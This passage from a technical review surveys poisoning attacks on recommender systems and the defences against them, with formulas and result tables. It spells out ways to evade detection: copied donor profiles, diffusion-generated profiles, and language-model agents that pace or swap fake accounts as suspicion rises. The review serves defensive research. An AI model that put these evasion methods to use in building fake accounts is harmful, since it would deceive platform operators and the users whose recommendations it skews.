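| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.19% |
| PGA | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.31% |
| Huang and colleagues | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.67% |

The detector nearly eliminated the older attacks and more than halved the damage from the new one. But while it caught about 36 of the 47 fake users, it also removed about 122 real people, so fewer than a quarter of the accounts it deleted were fake. With attacks of 1 per cent or less, the optimised profiles did no better than random ones when the detector was running.

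The test favoured the defender in two ways. The classifier was trained on 300 examples of exactly the attack it faced, which a real operator would not have, and the attackers had not designed their profiles around this detector. Huang and colleagues suggested that attackers could adapt to it, for instance by repeating films less often or by not requiring every fake user to rate the target.

### Training on simulated attacks

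Defenders can run the same kind of search. In adversarial training, which became popular for image classifiers, the defender repeatedly looks for the change that would harm the model most and trains the model to withstand it. The versions for recommenders differ in what the defender changes.

Adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which He and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the model's own parameters:

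$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\mathcal L(\theta;D)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\theta+\delta;D)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the shift $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low both with and without the shift, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss with the shift. In practice the defender approximates the worst shift with one step along the gradient. The trained model is less sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

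There are no fake users anywhere in that formula. A defender who wanted to prepare for poisoning itself would have to solve something like

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{F}\ H\big(\theta^*_w(F)\big)$$

where $w$ is whatever the defender controls about training, such as the weights on different ratings or some extra data. The attacker then chooses $F$, and training on $D\cup F$ under those settings produces $\theta^*_w(F)$. This puts a third level on top of the attacker's two. Every time the defender tries a new setting, they have to compute a complete attack, which itself requires repeated training.

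Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, moved closer to this. They argued that small perturbations do not match how poisoning works, and proposed adding simulated fake users to the training data. But they choose these users to reduce the model's training loss. If $A$ is the set of added users, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{A}\ \mathcal L(\theta;\,D\cup A)$$

Both steps are minimisations, so the method uses poisoning to strengthen the model without searching for the worst attack. Wu and colleagues reported that it improved robustness more than the defences they compared it with, in tests with five attacks on four datasets.

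APR applies perturbations of the same size to all users. The method in *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) refines this by estimating how vulnerable each user's recommendations are and applying larger perturbations to the more vulnerable users.

### Small shifts and new users

Xu, Wu and Lian (2024), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, object that adversarial training was meant for evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. They tested APR on a matrix factorisation against attacks that added about 3 per cent fake users to promote five unpopular films. They also tested their own defence and two robust factorisations, the trimmed one of Cheng and Hurley and one from 2017. The table gives the percentage of top-50 lists in MovieLens 1M that contained a target film, which was zero without an attack. MixRand, an attack from 2023,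 builds realistic profiles and gives the targets the top rating.

| Defence | PGA | MixRand | Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 100 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| APR | 45.3 | 77.3 | 2.9 | 50.1 |
| Trimmed factorisation | 19.7 | 100 | 67.1 | 59.9 |
| Robust factorisation (2017) | 21.4 | 7.5 | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' defence | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

APR nearly stopped the random attack, but the average attack still put its targets on half of all lists, although the two attacks differ only in how they rate the filler films. On Yelp, a larger dataset of business reviews, APR gave no protection against PGA, MixRand or the random attack. The targets appeared on at least 98 per cent of lists with APR and on 95 to 98 per cent without it, though these lists were 500 items long.

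One reason for such gaps is that nothing connects the size of the shift, $\epsilon$, to a number of fake accounts. In the one-number model above, a single fake profile moved $q$ by 0.79, so a defender who had trained for shifts of up to 0.1 would have been unprepared. Training on poisoned data can also lead to a solution far from the original one.

Simulating fake users directly would close that gap, but the defence would then depend on how well the simulation finds harmful attacks. The search stops at fake ratings that no small change improves, and much more harmful ones may exist elsewhere. On Huang and colleagues' recommender, PGA with 47 fake accounts achieved a hit ratio of 0.33 per cent for unpopular films, while a different search with the same number of accounts reached 2.06 per cent. A defender who simulated only PGA might have concluded that 47 fake accounts could do little damage.

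An attack's effectiveness also depends on the objective it optimises. In 2022, Li and colleagues found that leading gradient attacks focused mostly on the users least inclined towards the target item, and won over very few of them. Their own attack concentrates on users who are already fairly close to being recommended the item, and spreads the effort across communities with different tastes. It outperformed the older attacks on three datasets. A recommender trained against the older attacks would therefore have been prepared for an attacker who wasted much of the budget.

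### Retraining the model around each user

Xu and colleagues' defence adjusts the model each time a user asks for recommendations, rather than trying to make the whole model robust. The system finds the $k$ users whose learned representations are closest to that user's, trains the model a little further on those users' data alone, and makes its predictions. It restores the original parameters before serving the next person. Xu and colleagues reason that fake users are rare overall and should be even rarer among any one person's neighbours, so the extra training should undo most of the fake users' influence.

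In the MovieLens 1M tests above, with $k=12$, this defence worked far better than the others, and accuracy did not suffer. The extra training raised the time per user on Yelp from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds, a delay that a single user would not notice but eight times the computation for the operator. But against MixInf, an attack related to MixRand that estimates which fake users would do the most harm, the defence still left the targets on 56 per cent of MovieLens lists. On Yelp, trimmed factorisation did better against the random attack, keeping the targets to under 1 per cent of lists, compared with 18.5 per cent for this defence.

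Choosing $k$ is also difficult. Xu and colleagues kept it the same for every attack, but it ranged from 7 to 900 across datasets and models. An operator who has never seen an attack on their own system would have little to guide the choice.

Xu and colleagues also proved a theorem about their method, and describe its ability to undo fake users' influence as certified. The theorem bounds the gap between the model's loss on the neighbours' data after the extra training and the lowest possible loss on those data. It requires a convex loss function, which matrix factorisation does not have. More importantly, it does not establish that the neighbours are genuine. If several of the twelve are fake, the model with the lowest loss fits their ratings.

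An attacker could try to cause that by building profiles close to one audience, as the segment attack does. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the data and the model, but they tested seven existing attacks, none of which was designed to counter the extra training. Their plots showed that optimised fake users often sit among the real ones, so building profiles close to one audience is the obvious attack to try next.

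Another defence was to build the detector into the recommender and train the two together. GraphRfi, which does this, needs examples labelled as real or fake. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) introduced an attack called MetaC that defeats GraphRfi, and traced the failure to those labels, which are hard to get right in practice. The paper also presented a revised detector that allows for uncertain labels and outperformed other defences in the paper's tests.

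### Profiles from a diffusion model

Harmful profiles tend to look odd, which helped the detector in Huang and colleagues' test, and attackers have meanwhile worked on this weakness. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) presents an attack called DLDA. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps.

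DLDA guides each step with the learned representations of the target item and of a real user who has interacted with it. This steers the fake profile towards the habits of people who might like the target. An extra term in the training loss pushes the fake users' representations apart so that they do not form a tight cluster. DLDA also draws each profile's length at random, which removes the identical lengths that had made simulated attacks easy for the DePaul group's classifier to catch.

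Qiao and colleagues gave the attacker a random quarter of the data and no access to the recommender. The attacks promoted five unpopular items, using one fake user for every 100 real ones, on three datasets and five modern recommenders. DLDA had the highest hit ratio in all fifteen combinations. The table gives the hit ratios, in per cent for lists of 50 items, for four combinations chosen to include the smallest and largest improvements. Douban is a Chinese review site.

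| Dataset and recommender | No attack | Best earlier attack | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, LightCCF | 3.43 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| MovieLens 100K, LightGCN | 1.01 | 1.78 | 2.20 |
| MovieLens 1M, NGCF | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Douban, EGCF | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.82 |

In the second row, the best earlier attack was the bandwagon attack, which is two decades old. It beat three modern optimised or generated attacks, so a more elaborate search does not always find a better attack than a good hand-designed one.

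Qiao and colleagues also argue that DLDA's profiles are hard to detect. Their evidence is a set of anomaly scores on MovieLens 100K, and they did not report how many fake users a working detector would catch. One score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a user lies from the centre of the real population, adjusted for how much that population varies. Another comes from a classifier trained to separate real users from fake ones, and is higher when the classifier is less certain.

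| | Real users | CLeaR | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre | 1.63 | 1.59 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Variance of that distance | 0.345 | 0.847 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | – | 0.520 | 0.242 | 0.391 |

Qiao and colleagues treat a small distance from the centre as a sign of good disguise. A detector that looks only for outliers would miss these profiles, but they are closer to the centre than real users' profiles, and their distances vary less than a tenth as much. A detector that looked for groups of suspiciously typical users might find them. The classifier's uncertainty was also lower for DLDA's profiles than for CLeaR's. All these figures are rough, because a 1 per cent attack on this dataset uses only nine fake users. But they suggest that the term pushing the profiles apart helped, since the classifier's uncertainty fell to 0.280 without it.

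Some recommenders also use facts about their users, such as age or occupation, and a fake account whose ratings don't fit its stated age may stand out. To avoid this, *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) copies these details from real users and generates ratings to match them.

### Attacks with a handful of accounts

Most of these attacks need fake users equal to about 1 per cent of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. Mao, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this to 0.1 or 0.05 per cent in *IndirectAD* (November 2025).

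IndirectAD promotes a target item through a second item, the trigger, which is easier to promote to the chosen audience. The attacker uses a substitute model to find a suitable trigger, then builds fake profiles that promote it and also contain the target. Recommenders associate items chosen by the same users, so as the trigger reaches more users, the target does too.

Mao and colleagues tested this on four datasets and three recommenders. On Amazon book data, with ten fake accounts and an audience of users with similar tastes, IndirectAD raised the target's hit ratio in lists of 20 from zero to 1.14 per cent on one recommender. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts left it at zero. With five accounts, IndirectAD reached 0.38 per cent. The hit ratios for this dataset are all multiples of 0.0952 per cent, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 people. The ten accounts therefore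 reached about twelve of them and the five accounts about four. Against a randomly chosen audience, the figures for the same recommender fell to 0.40 and 0.01 per cent.

The results on MovieLens 1M are much weaker evidence. There, three fake accounts raised the hit ratio on one recommender from 6.41 to 6.72 per cent. But two runs of that recommender with no attack gave 6.41 and 7.04 per cent, so the apparent gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

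Mao and colleagues also ran two detectors. The first, an established method called Catch the Black Sheep, starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. Its AUROC against IndirectAD was never above 0.22, far below chance, so it consistently rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of at least 0.78, so the fake profiles do differ from real ones in a way this method measures. But an operator without known fakes would have no reason to reverse it.

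The second detector scores each profile by how often its items appear together across the whole dataset, without knowing which pair the attacker used. When all ten fake profiles contained both the trigger and the target, the detector's AUROC was 0.72 and the hit ratio was 0.74 per cent. When only three of the ten contained both, the AUROC fell to 0.61, about the same as for the earlier attack, and the hit ratio fell to 0.40 per cent. The attacker can therefore make the fake profiles harder to detect by accepting a smaller effect. Even an AUROC of 0.72 would be of little use to an operator, because more than a quarter of real users would look more suspicious than a typical fake one. In this dataset, the operator would have to sort through thousands of people to find ten fake accounts.

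## Detectors that learn from data, and profiles copied from real users

Most of the filters described so far measure features that a person chose, such as rating deviations or covariances, and attackers defeat them by changing those features. A detector can instead learn its own patterns from a user's embedding, the list of numbers a recommender uses to summarise that user's history. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) presented GraphRfi, an early system of this kind.

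### Scoring an embedding

*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (November 2026), by Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, examines how far an operator can trust such detectors. Its framework, VEIL, takes embeddings from LightGCN, a widely used recommender that treats ratings as links in a network. LightGCN gives every user and every item 64 starting numbers. It then computes new numbers for each user from those of the items they have rated:

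$$e_u^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i\in N(u)}\frac{e_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(i)|}}$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of items user $u$ has rated, and $N(i)$ is the set of users who have rated item $i$. Items get new numbers from their users in the same way. After three rounds, LightGCN averages the starting numbers and the three later versions to get the embedding. Training adjusts the starting numbers so that each user's embedding is a closer match for items the user has rated than for items the user has not.

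This calculation doesn't use the number of stars, so a user who gave a film 1 star has the same link to it as a user who gave it 5.

VEIL learns a list of weights $\theta$ from labelled pairs, each with one real profile $x^+$ and one fake profile $x^-$:

$$P(x^+ \text{ is the real one})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(x^+)-\phi(x^-))\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of profile $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the model's confidence. The model is a Bayesian logistic regression on the differences between embeddings, and it estimates a range of plausible weights. One version of VEIL fixes $\alpha$ at 1, a second learns it, and a third fits separate scores for real and fake profiles.

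### From generated profiles to copied ones

The VEIL researchers sampled 1,812 users from MovieLens 1M, added fake profiles that promoted five target films, and kept 30 per cent of all profiles for testing. They first used a mixture of random, average and bandwagon attacks, then AUSH, which generates profiles with a generative adversarial network, and then a version of AUSH with more varied profile lengths, filler films and rating styles.

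*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) tested the AUSH attack on a neural network recommender using MovieLens 100K. AUSH put random target items on 25 per cent of top-10 lists in its chosen audience, compared with 1 per cent for the average attack. On ratings of car products, though, AUSH reached only 2 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the older segment attack.

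In the last attack, each fake profile copied all the films and ratings of a real user, the donor, and added one to three of the target films. The table gives results for the version of VEIL with fixed $\alpha$. Average precision is the precision of the list of suspects, measured at each point where a fake appears and then averaged. Random guessing would score about 0.05 on the copied profiles.

| Attack | AUROC | Average precision |
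|---|---|---|
| Random, average and bandwagon | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| AUSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUSH with varied profiles | 0.942 | 0.423 |
| Copied profiles | 0.500 | 0.051 |

Across all three versions of VEIL, AUROC was between 0.936 and 1.000 on the generated profiles and between 0.48 and 0.51, about chance, on the copied ones. Even on generated profiles, an AUROC of 0.942 came with an average precision of only 0.423, so an operator working down the list would find many real users among the fakes. The tests did not include newer generated attacks, such as the diffusion-based DLDA.

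The high scores depended on labelled examples of the same attack. Simple anomaly scores need no labels. One such score, a profile's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding, had an AUROC on MovieLens 1M of 0.93 against the random and average attacks but 0.00 against the bandwagon attack, whose fake profiles all sat closer to their neighbours than real users did. Without labels, an operator would not know whether to suspect profiles that are unusually far from their neighbours or unusually close to them.

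VEIL's predicted probabilities did not reveal the failure either. Their calibration error, the typical gap between them and the actual share of fakes, rose from 0.006 on the classic attacks to 0.374 on the copied profiles. The learned value of $\alpha$ averaged 0.39 on the classic attacks, 0.69 on varied AUSH and 0.55 on the copies, so an operator could not have told from it that detection had fallen to chance on the copies.

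### Other datasets and other detectors

The researchers repeated the comparison on two more datasets, Amazon reviews of musical instruments and DVD ratings from CiaoDVD. They used a slightly different setup without AUSH, and reran MovieLens 1M under that setup for a fair comparison. They also trained a classifier on three of the older rating statistics, RDMA, WDMA and length variance. All figures are AUROCs.

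| Dataset | VEIL, classic attacks | VEIL, copied profiles | Rating statistics, classic attacks | Rating statistics, copied profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.982 | 0.584 |
| Musical Instruments | 0.990 | 0.805 | – | – |
| CiaoDVD | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.617 |

The fall is severe on MovieLens, moderate on Musical Instruments and slight on CiaoDVD, where VEIL was less accurate to begin with. The researchers could not explain this order, which matches neither catalogue size nor the number of ratings per user.

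The rating statistics also fail on copied profiles, because every rating except the target's comes from a real person and looks normal. In the earlier RDMA example, the target film added 0.063 to the score of a fake profile with four ratings. A copied profile on MovieLens has about 165 ratings, so the same film adds only 0.0015.

The choice of embedding also matters, but no method was best on every dataset. On Musical Instruments, embeddings from matrix factorisation gave an AUROC of 0.94 against copied profiles, compared with 0.80 for LightGCN. On CiaoDVD, LightGCN did better, with 0.85 compared with 0.76 for matrix factorisation.

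The researchers also tried SASRec, a recommender that reads a user's items in order. It first reached an AUROC above 0.999 on Musical Instruments, but a careless simulation had made the fakes easy to spot. The attack program had put every target item at the end of the profile and spaced the ratings at regular intervals. When the researchers gave each target the place and time of the donor's item it replaced, the AUROC fell to 0.90.

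### What Proposition 1 proves

The VEIL study also proves, in four steps, a general result (Proposition 1) about detectors whose only input is an embedding. Let $\pi(x)$ be the part of profile $x$ that the recommender uses, which for LightGCN is the user-item links without the star ratings.

1. The embedding depends on the profile only through $\pi(x)$, so $\phi(x)=\bar\phi(\pi(x))$ for some function $\bar\phi$.
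2. Assume that $\pi(x)$ has the same distribution among fake profiles as among real ones. The embeddings then have the same distribution too, because one function produces them all.
3. A detector computes its score from the embedding, so the scores of fake and real profiles also have the same distribution.
4. A random fake profile and a random real one are therefore equally likely to have the higher score. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is exactly 0.5.

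For example, suppose half of all real users have rated films A and B and the other half have rated A and C. An attacker creates fake profiles that copy the two histories equally often but give every film 5 stars. If a detector that ignores stars gives the two histories different scores, a random fake will score higher than a random real user a quarter of the time and tie half the time. The AUROC is therefore $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, which is no better than chance, although a detector that used the stars might be able to identify the fakes.

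The result covers every possible detector that uses the embedding, including larger neural networks and combinations of several models. In 2009, Hurley and colleagues left open whether attackers could make effective profiles that were statistically identical to real ones. The attacker's task is easier here because the profiles need to match real ones only in the information the embedding retains.

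Copied profiles meet the assumption only approximately. Each one contains at least one of the five target films, which appears in the links that LightGCN uses. If 5 per cent of real users had rated at least one of those films, a detector given the five titles could flag everyone who had rated one. It would catch every fake profile, with an AUROC of 0.975, regardless of profile length.

The researchers describe the proposition as an idealised limit that the attack approaches as the inserted films make up a smaller share of each profile. It gives no bound for profiles that match only approximately, and in the example above a single film is enough to identify a fake. The fall to chance on MovieLens is therefore an experimental finding about these embeddings and this detector. Although VEIL had trained on labelled fakes promoting the same five films, its AUROC was 0.74 on its training profiles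 and 0.50 on new ones.

LightGCN seems to hide the copies because its averaging pulls each one towards its donor. The researchers confidently identified the donors of 81 of the 91 fake profiles. On average, a copy was 1.98 from its donor in LightGCN's embedding and 3.09 in matrix factorisation's, while the distance to a random real user was about 11 in both. Detection was also somewhat better with matrix factorisation, at 0.63, but a comparison of one attack on one dataset does not prove the cause.

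The researchers also trained an embedding model directly on the real and fake labels, and with it VEIL scored 0.998 on the classic attacks. They expected this, because the embeddings already encoded the labels. They did not test that model on copied profiles, so it is unknown whether an embedding designed for detection would keep the clue that LightGCN loses.

### Comparing the raw profiles

A much simpler method catches the copies. It measures the overlap between two users' sets of rated items, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard similarity:

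$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The detector needs no training or labels. It scores each profile by its highest overlap with any other profile. If a donor has rated 50 films and the copy adds two, the overlap is 50/52, or 0.96. On the copied profiles, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 in the original MovieLens test, 0.92 in the version without AUSH, and 0.94 on each of the other two datasets.

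The overlap score finds the copies even though it ignores stars, as LightGCN does, so the missing stars cannot be the whole reason why the copies are hard to find in LightGCN's embedding. The sets of items contain enough information to find them, but LightGCN loses that information when it compresses and averages the sets.

A serious drawback for the operator is that the method makes donors look suspicious as well as their copies, because the similarity between two profiles is the same in both directions. In the original MovieLens test, the closest match for 90 real users was a fake profile with an overlap of at least 0.5, almost one such user for each of the 91 fakes. Average precision was therefore only 0.50 to 0.57 across the four tests. When the researchers used the labels to leave the likely donors out of the comparison, AUROC rose to almost exactly 1. An operator could probably separate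 many of the pairs by checking which account rated the films first, though the study did not test this.

The overlap score cannot replace other detectors either. Its AUROC was 0.34 to 0.39 on the classic attacks and 0.04 on varied AUSH, whose profiles overlapped with others much less than real users' did. The researchers recommend using it alongside learned detectors. It also requires comparing every pair of users, or about 169 million pairs for the 18,370 profiles in the Musical Instruments test.

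### How an attacker might respond

The VEIL study did not test an attacker who knew about the overlap check, so the following evasions are inferred. The attacker could copy only part of a profile. If a donor has rated 100 films and the fake profile keeps 40 of them and adds one target, the overlap falls to 40/101, or about 0.40. The attacker could also take 50 films from each of two such donors with little in common, which would give an overlap of about a third with each. How low the overlap must be to escape detection depends on how closely real users on the site resemble one another.

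Either change would make the profile less like a real person's, so a learned detector might then detect it. Varied AUSH profiles escaped the overlap check completely, but VEIL detected them with an AUROC of 0.94. If an operator used both methods, an attacker would need profiles that were different enough from every donor to pass the overlap check and realistic enough to pass VEIL. The study did not include a search for such profiles.

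Copying from a different site might avoid this trade-off, because the donor would not be in the data that the operator checks. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) used this idea before the VEIL study, in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*. They copied profiles from the film site Flixster into one recommender trained on MovieLens data, and from Netflix into another. Their method, CopyAttack, learned by trial and error which profiles to copy and how much of each to keep, using the recommendations shown to 50 accounts that the attacker already controlled as feedback.

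In the Flixster test, CopyAttack used at most 30 copied profiles to raise the hit ratio for obscure films in lists of 20 from 3.8 to 26 per cent. Copying profiles at random had almost no effect. The 26 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Fan and colleagues ranked each film against only 100 others, and a film placed at random would have reached the top 20 about a fifth of the time.

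The copied profiles would also have been easy to spot by their length, because they contained an average of 695 films, while the average user in the attacked data had rated about 23. The attack works best with donors who have rated the target film, and those donors tend to have long rating histories. An attacker could shorten the copies much more, but would have to test how much influence that removed.

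### A language model that reads the titles

None of these detectors uses the content of the items. A person who saw a profile mixing toddlers' cartoons, slasher films and obscure documentaries might suspect that a script had chosen them. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this kind of judgement.

The detector first looks for suspicious users by behaviour alone. It compresses each user's history with principal component analysis, then flags users who are too similar to another user or whose history contains too large a share of unpopular items. It treats all other users as genuine.

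A language model then reads the titles and other details of each suspect's items and judges whether the person is real. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct without further training, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do the same work. The smaller model wrote several answers for each profile, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The main reward was for the correct verdict, with a larger penalty for missing a fake than for accusing a real user. Smaller rewards encouraged clear reasoning that agreed with the verdict.

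They tested the system on MovieLens 1M, a set of news articles and a set of Amazon clothing reviews, with one fake user for every 100 real ones. The table shows averages over six attacks on MovieLens. The last column is calculated from the other two, for 60 fake and 6,040 real users.

| Detector | Fake users caught | Real users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA VarSelect | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1% |
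| Catch the Black Sheep | 95.0% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.7% | 0.7% | 56% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

These are the highest precision figures of any detector described here when tested with a realistic share of fake users. SemanticShield did nearly as well on the other two datasets, catching over 99 per cent of fake users and flagging at most about half a per cent of real ones. But its training examples came from the same six attacks, so Li and colleagues also tried two attacks it had not seen. It still caught at least 96.7 per cent of fake users on every dataset. This is good evidence that it learned more than the traits of particular attacks, although neither new attack was designed to fool a language model.

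Li and colleagues did not test copied profiles, which would be harder to identify. The first stage would probably flag them, because each closely resembles its donor, but it would flag the donor too. The language model would then have to distinguish two almost identical lists, both mostly chosen by a real person. If the target film suited the donor's taste, the titles would not show which list was the copy.

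An attacker can also use a language model to invent a coherent person. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Agent4SR, an attack that gives each fake user a character and a memory. The fake user rates or reviews the target, then looks through batches of recommended items over several rounds and picks those that suit the character.

In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), who also built VEIL, report testing Agent4SR against a detector they call SemanticShield. It had an average F1 of 0.716, compared with 0.825 for their own detector. This result is weak evidence about Li and colleagues' system, because the detector described in *TH-GNN* looks for unusual review text rather than judging a list of items. The figures also do not fit together. The text detector did almost as well on MovieLens, which has no review text,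 as on the other datasets. It reportedly caught 75 per cent of fake users and flagged 9.6 per cent of real ones. Even at the largest attack size, five fakes for every 100 real users, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.41, unless the test set contained far more fakes than the attack added.

### A coordinated group of fake users

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, a system in which language-model agents run a whole campaign. A coordinator directs a group of fake accounts over up to 18 rounds. In each round, an account can explore how the site responds, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target or do nothing.

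The coordinator sees only what the site recommends to the coordinator's fake accounts and whether the site accepts their ratings. After each round, it computes a suspicion score from five equally weighted warning signs: ratings that the site rejected, ratings that it seems to have discounted, weak movement of the target, a run of bad rounds, and overlap between the items that two fake accounts rated. When the score rises, the coordinator slows the campaign, or rests or replaces the most exposed accounts.

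On MovieLens 100K, with a matrix factorisation recommender, AGAS raised the top-10 hit ratio for unpopular targets from 0.18 to 4.0 per cent. The best earlier attack, AgentAttack, reached 1.36 per cent. It also uses a language model, but only to choose among fake profiles that older methods generated.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors. BaseDetect is the DePaul group's classifier, PCASelectUsers is PCA VarSelect, and DHAGCN analyses the network of users and items. GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups of colluding accounts. The table gives their results on MovieLens 1M.

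| Detector | Recall, AgentAttack | Precision, AgentAttack | Recall, AGAS | Precision, AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.330 | 0.348 |
| DHAGCN | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.315 | 0.338 |
| PCASelectUsers | 0.770 | 0.935 | 0.285 | 0.365 |
| GAGE | 0.738 | 0.882 | 0.295 | 0.348 |
| MD-CBA | 0.722 | 0.866 | 0.285 | 0.342 |

AGAS cut recall by more than half for every detector, but the results are hard to interpret. BaseDetect's accuracy against AGAS was 0.372. If all three measures have their usual meanings, almost half of the accounts in the test must have been fake, and the detector must have flagged about 59 per cent of real users but only 33 per cent of fake ones. The same calculation for AgentAttack implies that it flagged about 7 per cent of real users. It is unclear why a different attack would make the detector flag so many more real users.

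None of the five detectors uses a language model, and Li and colleagues published SemanticShield a year before AGAS appeared, so neither study tested SemanticShield against AGAS. Their shared tests cannot settle the question indirectly either, because the results conflict. When both studies ran PCA VarSelect on MovieLens 1M against an older attack called PoisonRec, Li and colleagues reported that it caught none of the fake users, while Nguyen and colleagues reported 75 per cent.

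If someone did run the test, SemanticShield's first stage would probably matter most. It looks for unpopular items and close resemblance between accounts, whereas AGAS instructs its accounts to rate popular or related items as cover and tries to keep the accounts from overlapping. Any AGAS account that passed the first stage would count as genuine, and the language model would never read the titles of the items it rated. An operator could instead send every user to the language model, at a much higher cost.

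## What a test against known attacks can and cannot show

Good results against known attacks do not show how well a defence would work against an attack that nobody has invented yet. Every defence described so far has this limitation. It follows from what robustness means, so better experiments can reduce it but cannot eliminate it.

### The minimum over all possible attacks

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, define robustness in a way that covers every set of fake ratings. Let $M$ be the genuine rating matrix, and let $\mathcal L(M,e)$ be the set of all matrices that an attacker could make by adding at most $e$ rows to it. Each new row is a fake profile and can contain any ratings, while the genuine rows stay as they are. If $Q(M')$ measures how well the recommender performs after training on the matrix $M'$, its worst-case robustness is

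$$R(e)=\min_{M'\in\mathcal L(M,e)}Q(M')$$

Jia and colleagues measure performance separately for each user by counting how many items from a chosen set still appear in that user's top-N list. The set might be the items the system would recommend without an attack. For a push attack, $Q$ could instead be the share of users whose lists do not contain the target item.

A test picks a few matrices $M'_1,\dots,M'_k$ from this set, trains the recommender on each and records the results. The lowest of those results cannot be below the minimum over the whole set:

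$$R(e)\le\min_{j=1,\dots,k}Q(M'_j)$$

A test therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. Further tests can reduce that bound, but they cannot establish a lower bound unless they cover every attack in the set. A certificate provides a lower bound $r$ with a proof that $R(e)\ge r$.

For the defence that retrains the model around each user, four attacks on MovieLens 1M put the upper bound at 95.8 per cent of lists kept free of the targets. A fifth attack, MixInf, lowered it to 44 per cent, and nobody knows how much lower the true minimum is.

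Studies that report averages are even further from the minimum. In research on classifiers, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects to averaging over random targets, because some are much easier to poison than others. It advises defenders to look for the most vulnerable targets in advance, using only the clean model. Recommenders have the same problem, since films with few ratings are the easiest to push and an average over many films hides how vulnerable they are.

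There are far too many possible attacks to test them all. In MovieLens 100K, a fake profile can give each of 1,682 films one of five ratings or leave it blank, which makes $6^{1682}$, or about $10^{1309}$, possible profiles for one fake user. A 1 per cent attack uses nine fake users, and there are about $10^{11774}$ ways to choose their profiles. Even under realistic limits, where a fake user must give the target 5 stars and rate exactly 50 other films, there are still about $10^{131}$ possible profiles for that user.

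A proof can still cover a large set of attacks. Take the mediocre film from the earlier example, with 30 genuine ratings averaging 2, on a site that displays the plain average. Each of five fake accounts can add at most one rating of at most 5, so the average cannot exceed $(60+25)/35=2.43$. This bound holds for every possible set of five profiles because the average depends only on this film's ratings and goes up whenever one of them does. In a matrix factorisation, the filler ratings matter too, and their effect passes through a training process that can settle on different solutions, so no comparably simple argument identifies the worst case.

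### What random sampling can add

Statistics can turn a series of failed attacks into a bound of a different kind. Suppose an operator generates $k$ attacks at random and none succeeds. If a share $p$ of such attacks would succeed, the chance of drawing $k$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{3}{k}$$

If 1,000 sampled attacks all fail, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of attacks drawn from the same distribution would succeed. If the sample contained only random attacks with 3 per cent filler, the bound does not cover any other attack, and a real attacker is free to use one.

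A low attack success rate also offers little protection against someone who is searching for the cases where the defence fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. The operator might reasonably ignore the fault if only chance could trigger it, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

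For example, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports that randomly placed snowflakes barely affected an image classifier, while optimised ones caused confident mistakes and did more harm even when the snow was lighter.

Confidence intervals can mislead in the same way. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* reports VEIL's AUROC against the classic attacks as 1.000, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.999 to 1.000 over eight runs. The interval was correct, but it measured only how much the result varied when the detector was refitted to the same data, and did not reflect the detector's fall to chance against copied profiles.

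### Designing the attack after the defence

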